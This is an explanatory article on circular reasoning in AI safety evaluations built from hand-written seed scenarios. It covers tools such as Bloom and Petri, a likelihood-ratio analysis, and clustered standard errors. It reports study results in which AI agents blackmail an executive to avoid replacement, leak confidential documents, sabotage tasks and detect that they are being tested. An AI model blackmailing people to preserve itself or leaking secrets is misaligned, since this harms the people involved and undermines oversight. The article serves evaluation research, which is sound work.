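# Circularity in evaluation suites generated from hand-written examples

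## What is a seeded evaluation suite, and where does the circularity come from?

Behavioral evaluation is the part of AI safety research that tests what a model does in a given situation, as distinct from what it knows. Much of this work looks for misalignment, which is conduct that goes against the intentions of the people who built or deployed the model, such as deceiving a user, sabotaging a task or resisting shutdown. Usually, a researcher invents a situation, called a *scenario*, and gives the model being tested, the *target model*, a role in it, often with an inbox or a few simulated software tools. A *judge*, now more often another language model than a person, then reads the transcript and scores it.

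A *hand-authored scenario* is one that a person wrote. Because people write slowly, researchers often use a language model, the *generator*, which can produce hundreds of scenarios from a small starting point, the *seed*. The seed may be a single sentence describing the behavior being tested, or it may include finished scenarios and transcripts of earlier tests. Generation is *seeded* when the generator's prompt contains the hand-authored scenarios, or transcripts from them, that researchers will later compare the results against. It is *unseeded* when the generator works only from a description of the behavior, and *differently seeded* when its examples do not derive from the comparison set.

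The generator is given the hand-written scenarios as examples, so if a model misbehaves about as often in the generated scenarios as in the originals, the larger set does not independently confirm the results from the smaller one.

### Why there are so few hand-authored scenarios

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested whether models working as office agents would blackmail people or leak secrets when their goals clashed with those of their employer. In *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count three scenarios in that study and object that they are contrived and lack diversity. Their replacement has 35, one for each combination of seven industries and five kinds of threat to the agent, such as a shutdown or the loss of a tool. For each scenario, they worked out the threat and the opportunity for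 misconduct by hand, built a set of tools, two or three small tasks and a separate scoring rubric, and revised the result until they judged it realistic. Combining every industry and threat with all seven of their types of opportunity would have taken 245 scenarios, though not every opportunity is a credible response to every threat. They consider even 35 scenarios too few to conclude which threats provoke the most misconduct.

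Other public tests are of similar size. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) lists a sabotage testbed with 17 environments, a set of five stealth tasks, and 110 prompts on brand bias that all follow one format. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the second release of a testing tool that runs on short written instructions, shows how much work such tests take. The team added 70 instructions, for a total of 181. They spent most of their time thinking up possible behaviors and situations, then drafted instructions, tried them on a few models, read the transcripts and rewrote whatever had gone wrong.

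Hand-written tests also become less useful over time. Anthropic gives two reasons: the scenarios can leak into the training data of later models, and models can improve until a test no longer measures what it was designed to measure. More scenarios also help statistically, because running one scenario a thousand times gives a precise rate for that scenario but little information about the behavior in others.

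Automatic generation could ease all these problems. Gupta and colleagues produced four benchmarks in a few days, each with 100 test runs per suite, and ran three suites per behavior on each of 16 models, for a total of 19,200 runs. But generation still takes effort. In *The Shadow Self* (2026), a study of value misalignment in AI agents, one long prompt containing all the requirements produced shallow scenarios with little variety. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) name diversity at scale as one of three main obstacles to testing alignment. They combined automatic generation, automated probing and hand-writing to produce their 904 scenarios, and people reviewed every machine-written item.

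### How Bloom turns a seed into a suite

Bloom, the open-source generation tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, is a good case to study because Gupta and colleagues publish the seed behind each benchmark and ask others to cite the seed with any result. The seed is a configuration file containing a plain-language description of the behavior, any example transcripts, the choice of model for each of the four stages that follow, and settings such as conversation length.

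In the *understanding* stage, a language model reads the description and the transcripts and writes an account of what the researcher wants to measure, covering how the behavior comes about, why it matters, and a summary of the examples. Bloom reuses this account to keep the agents in the pipeline on track and to stop them from refusing the work on safety grounds. Meridian Labs' *Pipeline*, which documents a later version of the tool, specifies that the model records how the evaluator drew the behavior out of the target in each example and which parts of the conversation show it. The material passed to later stages therefore includes the method that worked.

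In the *ideation* stage, a model writes the scenarios. Each one describes the situation, the simulated user, the target's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the conversation), the environment, and an example of how the behavior might appear. Bloom's standard prompt includes instructions to "be creative" and not to "fixate too heavily on any seed examples". A diversity setting controls how many separate ideas the suite contains. At 0.2, a suite of 50 consists of ten distinct scenarios plus four altered versions of each. The suite's *effective number* of scenarios, meaning the number of independent scenarios that would give the same statistical precision, is between ten and fifty. It is closer to ten the more similarly the target behaves across versions of the same idea.

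In the *rollout* stage, an agent runs the test. It writes the final system prompt and the opening message, then plays the user and simulates any tool responses, improvising in response to the target. It stops when it reaches the maximum number of turns or has elicited the behavior.

In the *judgment* stage, a model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behavior, and another model writes a report on the whole suite. The main metric is the *elicitation rate*, the share of runs that reach a set threshold, here a score of 7. For example, Anthropic reports a self-preservation rate of 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.85 for the older Claude Opus 4.1.

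The example transcripts enter at the first stage, but they can influence more than the scenarios. In the later version that Meridian Labs documents, the ideation stage also writes the judge's scoring rubric from the same account of the behavior. An example can therefore affect what counts as misbehavior as well as the situation in which the judge looks for it. The researcher's expectations also shape the suite. Gupta and colleagues recommend generating a few sample evaluations first, checking whether they capture what the researcher intends, and adjusting the prompts and settings until they do. This is sensible practice for building a measuring tool, but it means that the final suite has been adjusted to fit the researcher's own idea of the behavior.

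The seeds of the released benchmarks are short:

- For self-preservation, Gupta and colleagues supplied one transcript, a case of blackmail from *Agentic Misalignment*. The tests run for five turns in a simulated environment with no user.
- For instructed long-horizon sabotage, where the target has orders to pursue a hidden harmful goal alongside an ordinary task, they supplied two trajectories (records of complete runs) from SHADE-Arena, the testbed with 17 environments. These tests run for 15 turns.
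- For delusional sycophancy, where a model plays along with a user's delusions, they supplied two real-world cases of health-related sycophancy. The tests are five-turn conversations.

A fourth benchmark, on self-preferential bias, was inspired by a test in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card (the safety report released with the model). Gupta and colleagues separately compare Bloom's results with the card's.

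### Petri: instructions in place of examples

In Petri, the tool whose instruction-writing Anthropic described, a "seed" is instead a written instruction, often a paragraph long. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes how an *auditor* model reads the seed, makes up a user, drafts the system prompt and converses with the target for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can rewind and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on up to 38 built-in dimensions, ranging from sycophancy to signs that the target has detected the test.

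Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes Petri as "bring your own scenarios", while Bloom produces scenarios from a description of the behavior. A person therefore chooses the premise of every Petri test, and the auditor fills in the rest. How much it fills in depends on the instructions. When Anthropic's team revised the older instructions, they found that vague ones led the auditor to supply unrealistic details. They often fixed this by adding concrete background, which made the scenarios more realistic and left the auditor less to invent.

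Gupta and colleagues describe a typical workflow in which Petri finds instances of a behavior and Bloom then measures how widespread it is. If a Petri transcript is used as an example in Bloom, the Bloom suite is seeded from that Petri run, even though no person wrote the transcript line by line.

### A heavily seeded suite: ForesightSafety-SAGE

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, took seeding much further. Their suite tests AI agents for 16 subcategories of risk, including drifting from the original objective, ignoring an order to stop, and making decisions that belong to a human. For each subcategory, they first wrote a specification called a scenario family. It fixes how the failure happens, what authority the agent has, the safe and risky courses of action, the kinds of tools available, how the simulated user applies pressure, and what the judge should count as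 unsafe.

Human experts then wrote seven complete scenarios for each specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 received the specification, the seven scenarios, and a list of domains and themes already in use, and wrote 100 candidates per subcategory. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the candidates for quality. After rule-based checks and limits on how many could come from any one domain, Jia and colleagues kept 60 per subcategory. Across the 16 subcategories, this produced 1,072 scenarios, of which experts wrote 112 and GPT-5.4 wrote 960. GPT-5.4 also played the pressuring user in the tests and served as the main judge.

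Two annotators rated 160 of the generated scenarios, and 95.9% of their ratings were passes. They judged whether each scenario fitted its risk label, was realistic, and had tools that suited the task. These are reasonable checks on quality, but they don't test whether the scenarios are independent of the experts' examples, since a near copy of an expert's scenario would do well on all three.

The suite contains both authored and generated scenarios, but Jia and colleagues publish no table comparing the two. The closest data is in an appendix on whether safer agents were also less useful. For that analysis, they examined the 112 authored scenarios separately and report that the 12 target models behaved unsafely in 53.6% of those runs, compared with 47.1% for the whole suite. Since authored scenarios make up about a tenth of the suite, the rate on the generated ones would be about 46.3%, some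 seven points lower than on the authored ones. This estimate is valid only if the same judge scored both sets of runs. GPT-5.4 judged the authored subset, but Jia and colleagues do not specify whether the 47.1% comes from GPT-5.4 or is an average over the four judges they used elsewhere. Some of the gap could be a difference between judges.

### How strong is a seed?

Seeds range from a one-line description to a nearly finished scenario, and the more a seed specifies, the less a generated scenario can differ from it. Two methods that generate scenarios from lists of topics are near the less detailed end. *The Shadow Self* combines motives with risky actions. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), which studies agents that overstep their limits to get a task done, pairs a domain with either loyalty or self-preservation, then has a model rewrite the plot until the dilemma is sharp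 enough to pass a threshold. At the other end, the later version of Bloom has an option that Meridian Labs' *Behaviors* calls "noise", in which the generator changes only an inconsequential detail, such as the user's name or the name of a tool.

| Seed, from weakest to strongest | What the generator receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A statement of the behavior | Bloom without example transcripts |
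| Topic list | Headings to combine, such as domains and motives | *The Shadow Self*; *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* |
| Written specification | Instructions that fix the premise, the pressure or the tools | Petri's seed instructions |
| One example | A complete scenario or transcript | Bloom's self-preservation benchmark |
| Several examples | Two or more scenarios or transcripts | Bloom's sabotage benchmark; ForesightSafety-SAGE |
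| Near-verbatim template | A scenario in which only small details may change | Bloom's "noise" variations |

This order is rough. A specification as detailed as those of Jia and colleagues may constrain the generator more than a single transcript would, and several widely differing examples may constrain it less than one would. Users also have a practical reason to choose the stronger end of the order. Meridian Labs advises them to supply two to five examples, saying that these make the generated scenarios more realistic and more diverse.

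A seed's strength is separate from its origin. Four transcripts from an unrelated study make a strong seed, but a suite generated from them is differently seeded, so its agreement with the hand-authored set would count for more. Conversely, a written specification contains no example scenarios, but if someone distilled it from the original scenarios, it carries over much of their design. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, the same specification guided the experts and the generator, so the two sets would still have shared a source if the seven examples had been removed from the prompt.

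### The circle, and three things "agreement" can mean

A researcher writes some scenarios, finds that a model misbehaves in them, and asks a generator for more of the same kind. The model misbehaves in the new scenarios too, and the researcher takes this as evidence that the first finding did not depend on how the original scenarios were written. This reasoning is circular because the generator was asked to imitate the originals. If some feature of the originals caused the misbehavior, such as a setup in which every option but the harmful one seems unavailable, the new scenarios may well share that feature, and the results will match for that reason alone. A copied feature that may itself cause the result is an *inherited framing*, and the share of generated scenarios that keep a given feature of the seed is its *carry-over rate*.

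Gupta and colleagues designed Bloom's sabotage benchmark to replicate trajectories from SHADE-Arena, and seeded it with two of them. They also list SHADE-Arena among the existing tests of sabotage, and describe Bloom's suites as "equivalent" to such tests. If someone ran both on the same models and found similar amounts of sabotage, the match would be good evidence that the replication had worked, but much weaker evidence that models sabotage at that rate in other kinds of situations.

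Removing the examples eliminates this particular circularity, but it doesn't make the generator an independent source of evidence. The people who write scenarios and the models that generate them may both leave out the same kind of failure, which is called a *shared blind spot*, and two sets that both omit it can agree perfectly.

How much the circularity matters depends partly on how the two sets agree. Agreement in *rates* means a target model misbehaves in about the same share of runs on both sets. Agreement in *rankings* means several target models fall in the same order on both sets, even if the rates differ. Agreement on *presence* means only that the behavior appears in both.

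Gupta and colleagues consider direct comparison of rates unreliable, because a Bloom suite is unlikely to contain the same mix of scenarios as an existing benchmark and models are sensitive to small changes of context. They instead checked whether Bloom gave higher scores to *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known behavior, than to ordinary models. Rankings can stay similar even when rates differ. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, the authored scenarios drew unsafe behavior more often than the suite as a whole, yet the same three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Doubao Seed 1.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did worst on both, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.1 did best. The share of unsafe runs on the authored scenarios ranged from under 1% to over 90%, and models that far apart would probably stay at the two ends of the ranking on almost any reasonable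 test, seeded or not.

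## When does agreement between two sets of scenarios count as independent evidence?

Suppose a target model blackmails a manager in a hand-written scenario and does the same in scenarios generated from it. The model may have a general tendency to blackmail people who threaten it, or it may be reacting to a peculiar feature of the original, such as a setup that leaves blackmail as the only way to avoid a shutdown. The results from the generated scenarios favor the first explanation only if they would be less likely under the second.

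### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds before the result by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing and a ratio of 9 turns even odds into nine to one.

Take one generated scenario at random, and say that it agrees with the originals if the target misbehaves in it. If the model has the general tendency, the chance of this is P(agree | tendency). If the feature is responsible, there are two cases to add up. With probability r, the carry-over rate, the generated scenario has kept the feature, and the target misbehaves with probability p₁. With probability 1 − r the scenario lacks the feature, and the target misbehaves with probability p₀, for whatever other reasons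 the scenario supplies. The likelihood ratio in favor of the tendency is therefore:

P(agree | tendency) / [r·p₁ + (1 − r)·p₀]

Suppose a model with the tendency misbehaves in 90% of scenarios, whether or not they have the feature. Another model only reacts to the feature, and misbehaves in 90% of the scenarios that have it and 10% of those that don't.

| Carry-over rate (r) | Chance of agreement if the feature is responsible | Agreement favors the tendency by | Disagreement favors the feature by |
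|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 9 | 9 |

If a researcher started at even odds, agreement would raise their confidence in the tendency to 51% at a carry-over rate of 0.95, 78% at 0.2, and 90% at zero. Partial copying weakens the evidence more than one might expect, since the likelihood ratio is only 1.8 even when the generator drops the feature from half its scenarios.

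These ratios are for a single scenario. Over several hundred independent scenarios, even a ratio of 1.05 could separate the two explanations, but only for someone who knew in advance, to within a point or two, how much misbehavior each one predicts. At a carry-over rate of 0.95, the tendency predicts misbehavior in 90% of the suite and the feature predicts it in 86%, and nobody can predict model behavior exactly enough to use that difference. With the feature gone, the predictions are 90% and 10%, so rough guesses are good enough.

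Removing the feature doesn't lower p₀. Suppose p₀ is 0.5 instead of 0.1, because the judge flags misconduct too readily or the generator tends to write scenarios that provoke it. The ratio at zero carry-over is then 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which is no better than copying the feature half the time.

The calculation also treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive, but both may be partly true. A model can have a weak tendency that the feature amplifies. In that case, it is more useful to measure how far the rate falls when the feature is removed than to choose one explanation.

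### Each rival explanation has its own carry-over rate

A suite has no single carry-over rate, because the generator may copy one feature nearly every time and another hardly ever. Suppose someone suspects that the model reacted to one sentence in the original. The generator rewrites the names, the company and the emails, and repeats that sentence in 5% of its scenarios. With the other numbers as before, agreement now favors the tendency by a factor of 6.4. The same suite can therefore be decent evidence that the result did not depend on exact wording, but almost no evidence about whether it depended on a premise that every scenario repeats.

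The philosopher of science Jonah Schupbach builds a general account of such reasoning on this point in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in liquid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in the pollen of one plant and suspected that the pollen's unusual size and shape were responsible, but pollen from other plants moved too. To test whether something alive in the pollen caused the motion, he tried powdered minerals, which also moved. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century the physicist Jean Perrin could conclude that the cause lay in the liquid itself, as Einstein's molecular explanation implied.

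Most of these experiments were nearly identical, but on Schupbach's account each was valuable because it could eliminate a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. He requires that the new result be nearly certain under the favored explanation and nearly impossible under the rival. When a test meets this condition and the predicted result occurs, the favored explanation gains support roughly in proportion to how plausible the rival was beforehand and how well the rival fit the earlier evidence. In the table above, only the bottom row comes near this standard. At a carry-over rate of 0.95, agreement would occur 86% of the time under the rival explanation, so observing it does not eliminate that explanation.

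Seeding is therefore not a fault in itself. A researcher could copy a hand-authored scenario almost word for word, add a second way for the model to avoid the shutdown, and rerun it. The copy would be about as strongly seeded as a scenario can be, but if the model still resorted to blackmail, that would be strong evidence against the idea that it acted because it had no alternative. An unseeded suite could provide weaker evidence on this question if most of its scenarios happened to leave the model no alternative.

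Disagreement can be informative even when the generator copies heavily. At a carry-over rate of 0.95, a scenario in which the target behaves well favors the feature by 1.4, a modest shift but a larger one than agreement produces. Close copies also make the cause easier to find, because a researcher has only a few differences to check. Schupbach gives the example of the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure seen in early electron micrographs of bacteria. Experimenters found that whether it appeared depended on how they had prepared the sample, and they concluded that the preparation had created it. In their review *Robustness analysis* (2023), Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen also count the discovery that a result is *not* robust among the benefits of the method. In a generated suite, the first thing to check is whether the generator wrote a poor scenario and the target detected that it was artificial.

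### Similar methods and shared judges

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, placed reliability and validity in psychological testing at two ends of one scale. Agreement between very similar methods shows that a measurement is reliable, meaning repeatable, while agreement between very different methods is evidence that they measure the trait itself, which is called *convergent validity*. Agreement between hand-written scenarios and close imitations of them belongs near the reliability end. It shows that the results are repeatable, which a useful test requires, but the test could still be measuring the wrong thing.

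Campbell and Fiske also proposed measuring several traits with each method. If scores for two unrelated traits correlate when the same method measures both, the method itself is affecting the scores. In model testing, a generated suite for sabotage and another for sycophancy might rank models in the same order only because the same generator wrote both and the same judge scored both.

Schupbach takes a simple argument for variety from the philosopher William Wimsatt. If five methods each mislead 20% of the time, and for unrelated reasons, all five mislead together only about 0.03% of the time. If they mislead for the same reason, the figure stays at 20%. However, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in the early 2000s that, in a Bayesian model of scientific testing, more varied evidence can confirm a hypothesis less than repetition does. Their model treated an unreliable source as one that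 answers at random. Claveau (2013) objected that unreliable sources are more often biased in one direction, and found that with this change fully independent evidence supported a hypothesis more than fully dependent evidence did, although a partial increase in independence could still weaken confirmation. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, also find that whether variety helps depends on how one models unreliability.

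*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, a later paper by Claveau and Grenier, contains a counterexample that carries over well to model testing. It involves a hypothesis, a consequence the hypothesis predicts, and a source that reports whether the consequence occurred. In model testing, the hypothesis is "this model has the tendency", the consequence is misbehavior in one kind of scenario, and the source is the judge. With the paper's numbers, the prior probability that the model has the tendency is 50%. A model with the tendency misbehaves in a given kind of scenario 33% of the time, and a model without it 1% of the time. The judge has a 75% chance of being reliable. An unreliable judge has a one-in-three chance of flagging everything, and otherwise it flags nothing.

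- One report of misbehavior raises the probability of the tendency to 79%.
- A second report from the same judge on the same consequence leaves it at 79%, because it was bound to match the first.
- A second report from the same judge on a *different* kind of scenario lowers it to 67%.

The last figure is correct, though it may look wrong. Even a model with the tendency would misbehave in both kinds of scenario only about one time in nine, so two positive reports also suggest that the judge flags everything. The probability that it does rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. If the second scenario is scored by another judge, whose reliability doesn't depend on the first judge's, Claveau and Grenier's formula gives 93%. In this example, changing the judge strengthens the evidence more than changing the scenario does.

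Such reversals happen only under particular conditions. When Claveau and Grenier compare one consequence with two fully independent ones, variety can hurt only if the presence of the consequence is stronger evidence for the tendency than its absence is against it. Blackmail and sabotage probably meet this condition, since even a badly behaved model may seldom do either, and a well-behaved one almost never should. When they let independence vary by degrees, slightly more varied consequences failed to strengthen the case in about 28% of the possible settings of their mathematical model. That share is not a probability, because nobody knows which settings are common in practice. They conclude that variety is a rule of thumb with many exceptions.

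### The parallel with climate models

Climate science has a well-developed version of this dispute. Researchers often trust a projection more when many climate models agree on it. Schupbach cites Pirtle and colleagues, who surveyed six leading climate journals and found 118 articles since 1990 that relied on agreement between models in this way. But modeling groups build new models from old ones and borrow components from each other, so two models with different names may run the same code for the atmosphere or the ocean. An error in that code would push both projections in the same direction. Counting agreeing models then overstates the number of independent checks, just as counting generated scenarios does when they all repeat one premise.

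The philosopher Eric Winsberg has proposed applying Schupbach's method to climate models. Suppose a model puts *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, above 2°C. The coarse grid that the model uses to divide up the globe might be responsible, so a modeler can halve the spacing and run it again. The treatment of clouds might also be responsible. Clouds are too small for a grid with cells 50 to 100 km across, so modelers represent them with simplified equations called a parameterization, and they can swap one parameterization for another. If the result stays above 2°C after one of these changes, the corresponding rival explanation becomes less plausible. Two models with the same cloud equations and different ocean code can test the ocean explanation but not the cloud one, for which their carry-over rate is 1.

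Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Winsberg's second example fails for two reasons. First, the true climate sensitivity cannot by itself explain what a computer model outputs. The explanation must also include the claim that the models are good enough to detect it, and not by luck. Second, if the two cloud parameterizations are real competitors, at most one of the models can be right for good reasons, so "both models are right" cannot explain why they agree. If the difference between the parameterizations is instead irrelevant to the result, the models were always going to agree, so the second run tested nothing.

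Harris uses a murder investigation to contrast two kinds of agreement. In one room, at most one person saw the crime, yet everyone names the same suspect without consulting the others. In the other room, either everybody saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so questioning a second person is pointless. A suite whose generator always copies the decisive feature from the hand-written examples is like the second room, because the two sets would agree whichever explanation was true.

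Harris argues that agreement in the first room should raise the detective's confidence, even though at most one of the speakers knows anything, and that Schupbach's account cannot explain why. The likelihood ratio handles both rooms. Unanimity in the first is more likely if the suspect is guilty, and in the second it is equally likely either way. This is a good reason to use the ratio as the general test and Schupbach's account as a guide to which rival explanation to try to rule out next.

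The parallel is imperfect in two respects. First, a behavioral test runs the actual target model, so misbehavior in a scenario is a direct observation of that model. This makes the test closer to Brown's pollen, the kind of case for which Harris accepts Schupbach's account, than to a climate simulation. But the office in the scenario is simulated, so a claim about what the model would do in a real office has to be inferred from simulations, as a claim about the real climate does. Agreement between two sets of simulated offices cannot justify that inference. Second, researchers can find shared code by reading it, but a generator leaves no record of what it reused, so they have to estimate the carry-over rate from the scenarios themselves.

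### How many scenarios is a generated suite worth?

Even if copying introduced no bias, it would lower a suite's effective number of scenarios, because scenarios generated from the same examples tend to produce similar results.

Suppose a suite has n scenarios in groups, or *clusters*, of m related scenarios each. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two scenarios in the same cluster. It is 0 if they are no more alike than scenarios from different clusters and 1 if they always give the same result. With n independent scores of variance σ², the average has variance σ²/n. Within a cluster, however, each score also varies together with the m − 1 others, and the extra terms multiply the variance of the average by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective number of scenarios is therefore:

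n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The 960 generated scenarios in ForesightSafety-SAGE fall into 16 groups of 60, and each group was generated from one specification and seven expert examples. The values of ρ in the table are illustrative, not measured. The margins are 95% intervals for a single target model that is tested once on each scenario and behaves unsafely in about 47% of them, the average rate for the whole suite.

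| Correlation within groups (ρ) | Effective number of scenarios | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960 | ±3 points |
| 0.1 | 139 | ±8 points |
| 0.3 | 51 | ±14 points |
| 1 | 16 | ±24 points |

Writing more scenarios per group soon adds little. With ρ at 0.1, ten times as many scenarios in the same 16 groups would raise the effective number only from 139 to 158, and the limit is 160, the number of groups divided by ρ. Doubling the number of groups, with the same number of scenarios in each, would double the effective number.

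Whether the 16 groups are the right clusters depends on the question. Jia and colleagues chose their risk subcategories deliberately. If someone cares only about the average over those 16, the differences between subcategories are part of what the suite measures and add no sampling error. The choice of examples still does, because other experts would have written a different seven for each subcategory. Each subcategory has only one set of examples, so an analyst cannot separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the subcategory.

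### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators don't have to guess ρ, because they can estimate the dependence from the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends doing this with *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that results from using only a sample. Miller's formula starts with the ordinary standard error and adjusts it by multiplying the differences from the overall average for every pair of scores within a cluster of related items. If related items tend to fall on the same side of the average, these products tend to be positive and the standard error grows. If there is no such pattern, the products roughly cancel.

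Miller applied this to three benchmarks, using Anthropic models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, where each mathematics problem appears in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. If the clusters within each test are treated as equal in size, the formula for the effective number gives ρ values of about 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, based on these ratios and the average cluster sizes. None of these is a safety test, and a model's answers to questions about one passage may be more or less alike than its conduct in related scenarios. Still, given these results, 0.1 and 0.3 seem reasonable values to try.

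Repeated runs of a single scenario also form a cluster. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that computes these standard errors, attributes Miller's threefold figure to repeated sampling, but the figure came from related questions. Miller calculates the effect of repeated runs separately. If difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each item twice cuts the variance of the average by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

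This limits any comparison with a very small hand-written set. Under the same assumption, the average over three scenarios has a margin of about 33 points either way, and running them more times does not narrow it. So a generated suite with a rate of 40% would "agree" with three hand-written scenarios that averaged 65%. Miller's main remedy for noisy comparisons is to give two models the same questions and analyze the differences question by question. That remedy can be used here only if the researcher can match each generated scenario to a particular original.

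Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, used a stricter definition of a scenario. They studied which of several conflicting instructions a model follows, using 1,080 scenarios written by agents running on Claude Opus 5. Their guide for the agents defines the effective sample size as the number of distinct base scenarios, so fifty variants of one skeleton count as one item. It forbids templates and scripts, and requires agents to check a register of situations already taken. Reviewers compared wording across the whole collection and could reject a batch outright. Laddha and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling scenarios, to avoid treating the nearly 1.9 million scored replies as independent observations.

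Their rule in effect sets ρ to 1 for variants of the same scenario. That is too strict when variants produce different behavior, but the error is a cautious one. The rule still doesn't make the 1,080 scenarios fully independent, because the agents all ran on the same model, worked from similar guidance, and read a file of sample scenarios and had to match the care taken in them. Any habit they got from this could appear throughout the collection.

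### A bias common to every cluster

Clustered standard errors cannot detect a bias shared by all the scores. Miller's formula assumes that the clusters are independent draws from a larger population, and it measures how far scores lie from the suite's own average. Suppose a judge gives every transcript two points too many on an open-ended scale. The average rises by two points, but the standard error stays the same because each score is still the same distance from the average. A larger suite would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the two-point error.

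In ForesightSafety-SAGE, GPT-5.4 wrote the generated scenarios in all 16 groups. If it tends to write situations in which the unsafe action is the only quick one, that tendency may raise the rate in every group, and a seventeenth group from the same process would probably have it too. Jia and colleagues had three models besides GPT-5.4 judge the runs. This tests for bias in the judging but not in the scenarios, because all the judges scored transcripts from the same scenarios.

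## What passes from the original scenarios into the generated ones?

A bias that runs through a whole suite can come from the generator's own habits or from the scenarios in its prompt. An original scenario can pass on four things. The easiest to see is its *surface content*, such as the names, the industry and the wording of the emails. The second is its *structure*, meaning what the model stands to lose, which actions it can take, and whom it can turn to. The third is any *hidden cause*, an unnoticed ingredient that drives the misbehavior. The fourth is the effect of *selection*, since researchers often publish a scenario because of how models behaved in it.

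Comparing the texts will catch copied content, but a generated scenario can share no sentence with its example and still have the same structure or hidden cause. The comparison also can't reveal selection, because that depends on which other scenarios the researchers tried and dropped.

### The original blackmail scenario

The blackmail scenario in *Agentic Misalignment* illustrates all four. Anthropic tested it on 16 models, with 100 samples each. The target plays Alex, an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without human approval. Emails in the inbox show that an executive named Kyle plans to replace Alex that day and is having an affair. In the main version, the system prompt gives Alex the goal of serving American interests, while the company is moving toward a more global outlook. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96%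 of samples, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

The team wrote the emails so that blackmail would look like the only option. The emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the CEO and the board are out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors share his views. Anthropic forced the choice because channeling misbehavior into a single act makes it easier to count and to compare across models. The team lists the forced choice as a limitation, along with the way the prompt puts the important facts close together. A model may have used the affair simply because stories that mention a detail like that usually use it later.

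Other versions separated the two motives. When Anthropic removed the goal conflict and described the replacement as an upgrade with the same priorities, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of samples, but the rate fell from 80% to about zero for GPT-4.1 and from 65% to 1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. No model resorted to blackmail when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict.

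| What passes on | In the blackmail scenario | How a researcher could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface content | The affair, the inbox, the deadline | Compare the texts |
| Structure | Blackmail looks like the only way to avoid replacement | List the options that each scenario leaves open |
| Hidden cause | A passage in the system prompt | Remove ingredients and rerun, in more than one version |
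| Selection | The team revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more | Ask how the authors found the scenario |

### Content and structure

Surface content carried over from the original scenarios can affect results, because models react to it as well as to the structure. In a related test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 one of eight goals, each in conflict with the company's plans, and an opportunity to leak confidential documents to a supposed rival. It leaked them in 84% of samples when its goal was individual autonomy, in 57% when the goal was to serve American interests, and in 2% when the goal was to put ethical principles first. A generator that changed every name in this scenario but kept the goal might therefore reproduce much of the original leak rate.

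A scenario's structure can also determine how models rank. With both a threat and a goal conflict, GPT-4.1 blackmailed more often than Claude Opus 3 (80% compared with 51%). With the threat alone, Claude Opus 3 blackmailed in 38% of samples and GPT-4.1 in almost none. A suite that always copied the goal conflict could therefore rank these models in the opposite order from a suite that always left it out, and each ranking would match that of the version used as the seed.

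Gupta and colleagues tested how examples affect the scenarios a generator writes. They had Claude Opus 4.1 produce 100 single-turn scenarios for measuring political bias, each built around one question from a user. Another model classified the questions by topic, type and ideological charge, the last on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly Democratic. In one variation, the team added two politically charged example questions from an OpenAI evaluation, one from each side. They ran every setting three times.

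The generated questions became noticeably more charged, on both sides, but did not drift toward the examples' topics or question types. Bloom's standard instruction not to fixate on the examples may have kept the generator away from their subjects, but it did not prevent the change in tone.

One plausible explanation is that the two examples had opposite politics but were both charged, and the generator reproduced the charge they shared. This inheritance is easy to miss because the topics look independent, and a surplus of heated questions from one side can offset a surplus from the other in an average. A model that stays neutral on calm questions but takes sides on heated ones would look more biased on this suite than on one written without the examples. This is an inference, because the experiment classified the questions and not any model's answers.

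The choice of generator and its source material also influenced tone. GPT-5 wrote almost all neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic charge than any other model. When Gupta and colleagues let the generator search the web and pointed it to the two parties' platforms, it wrote mostly neutral questions about policy.

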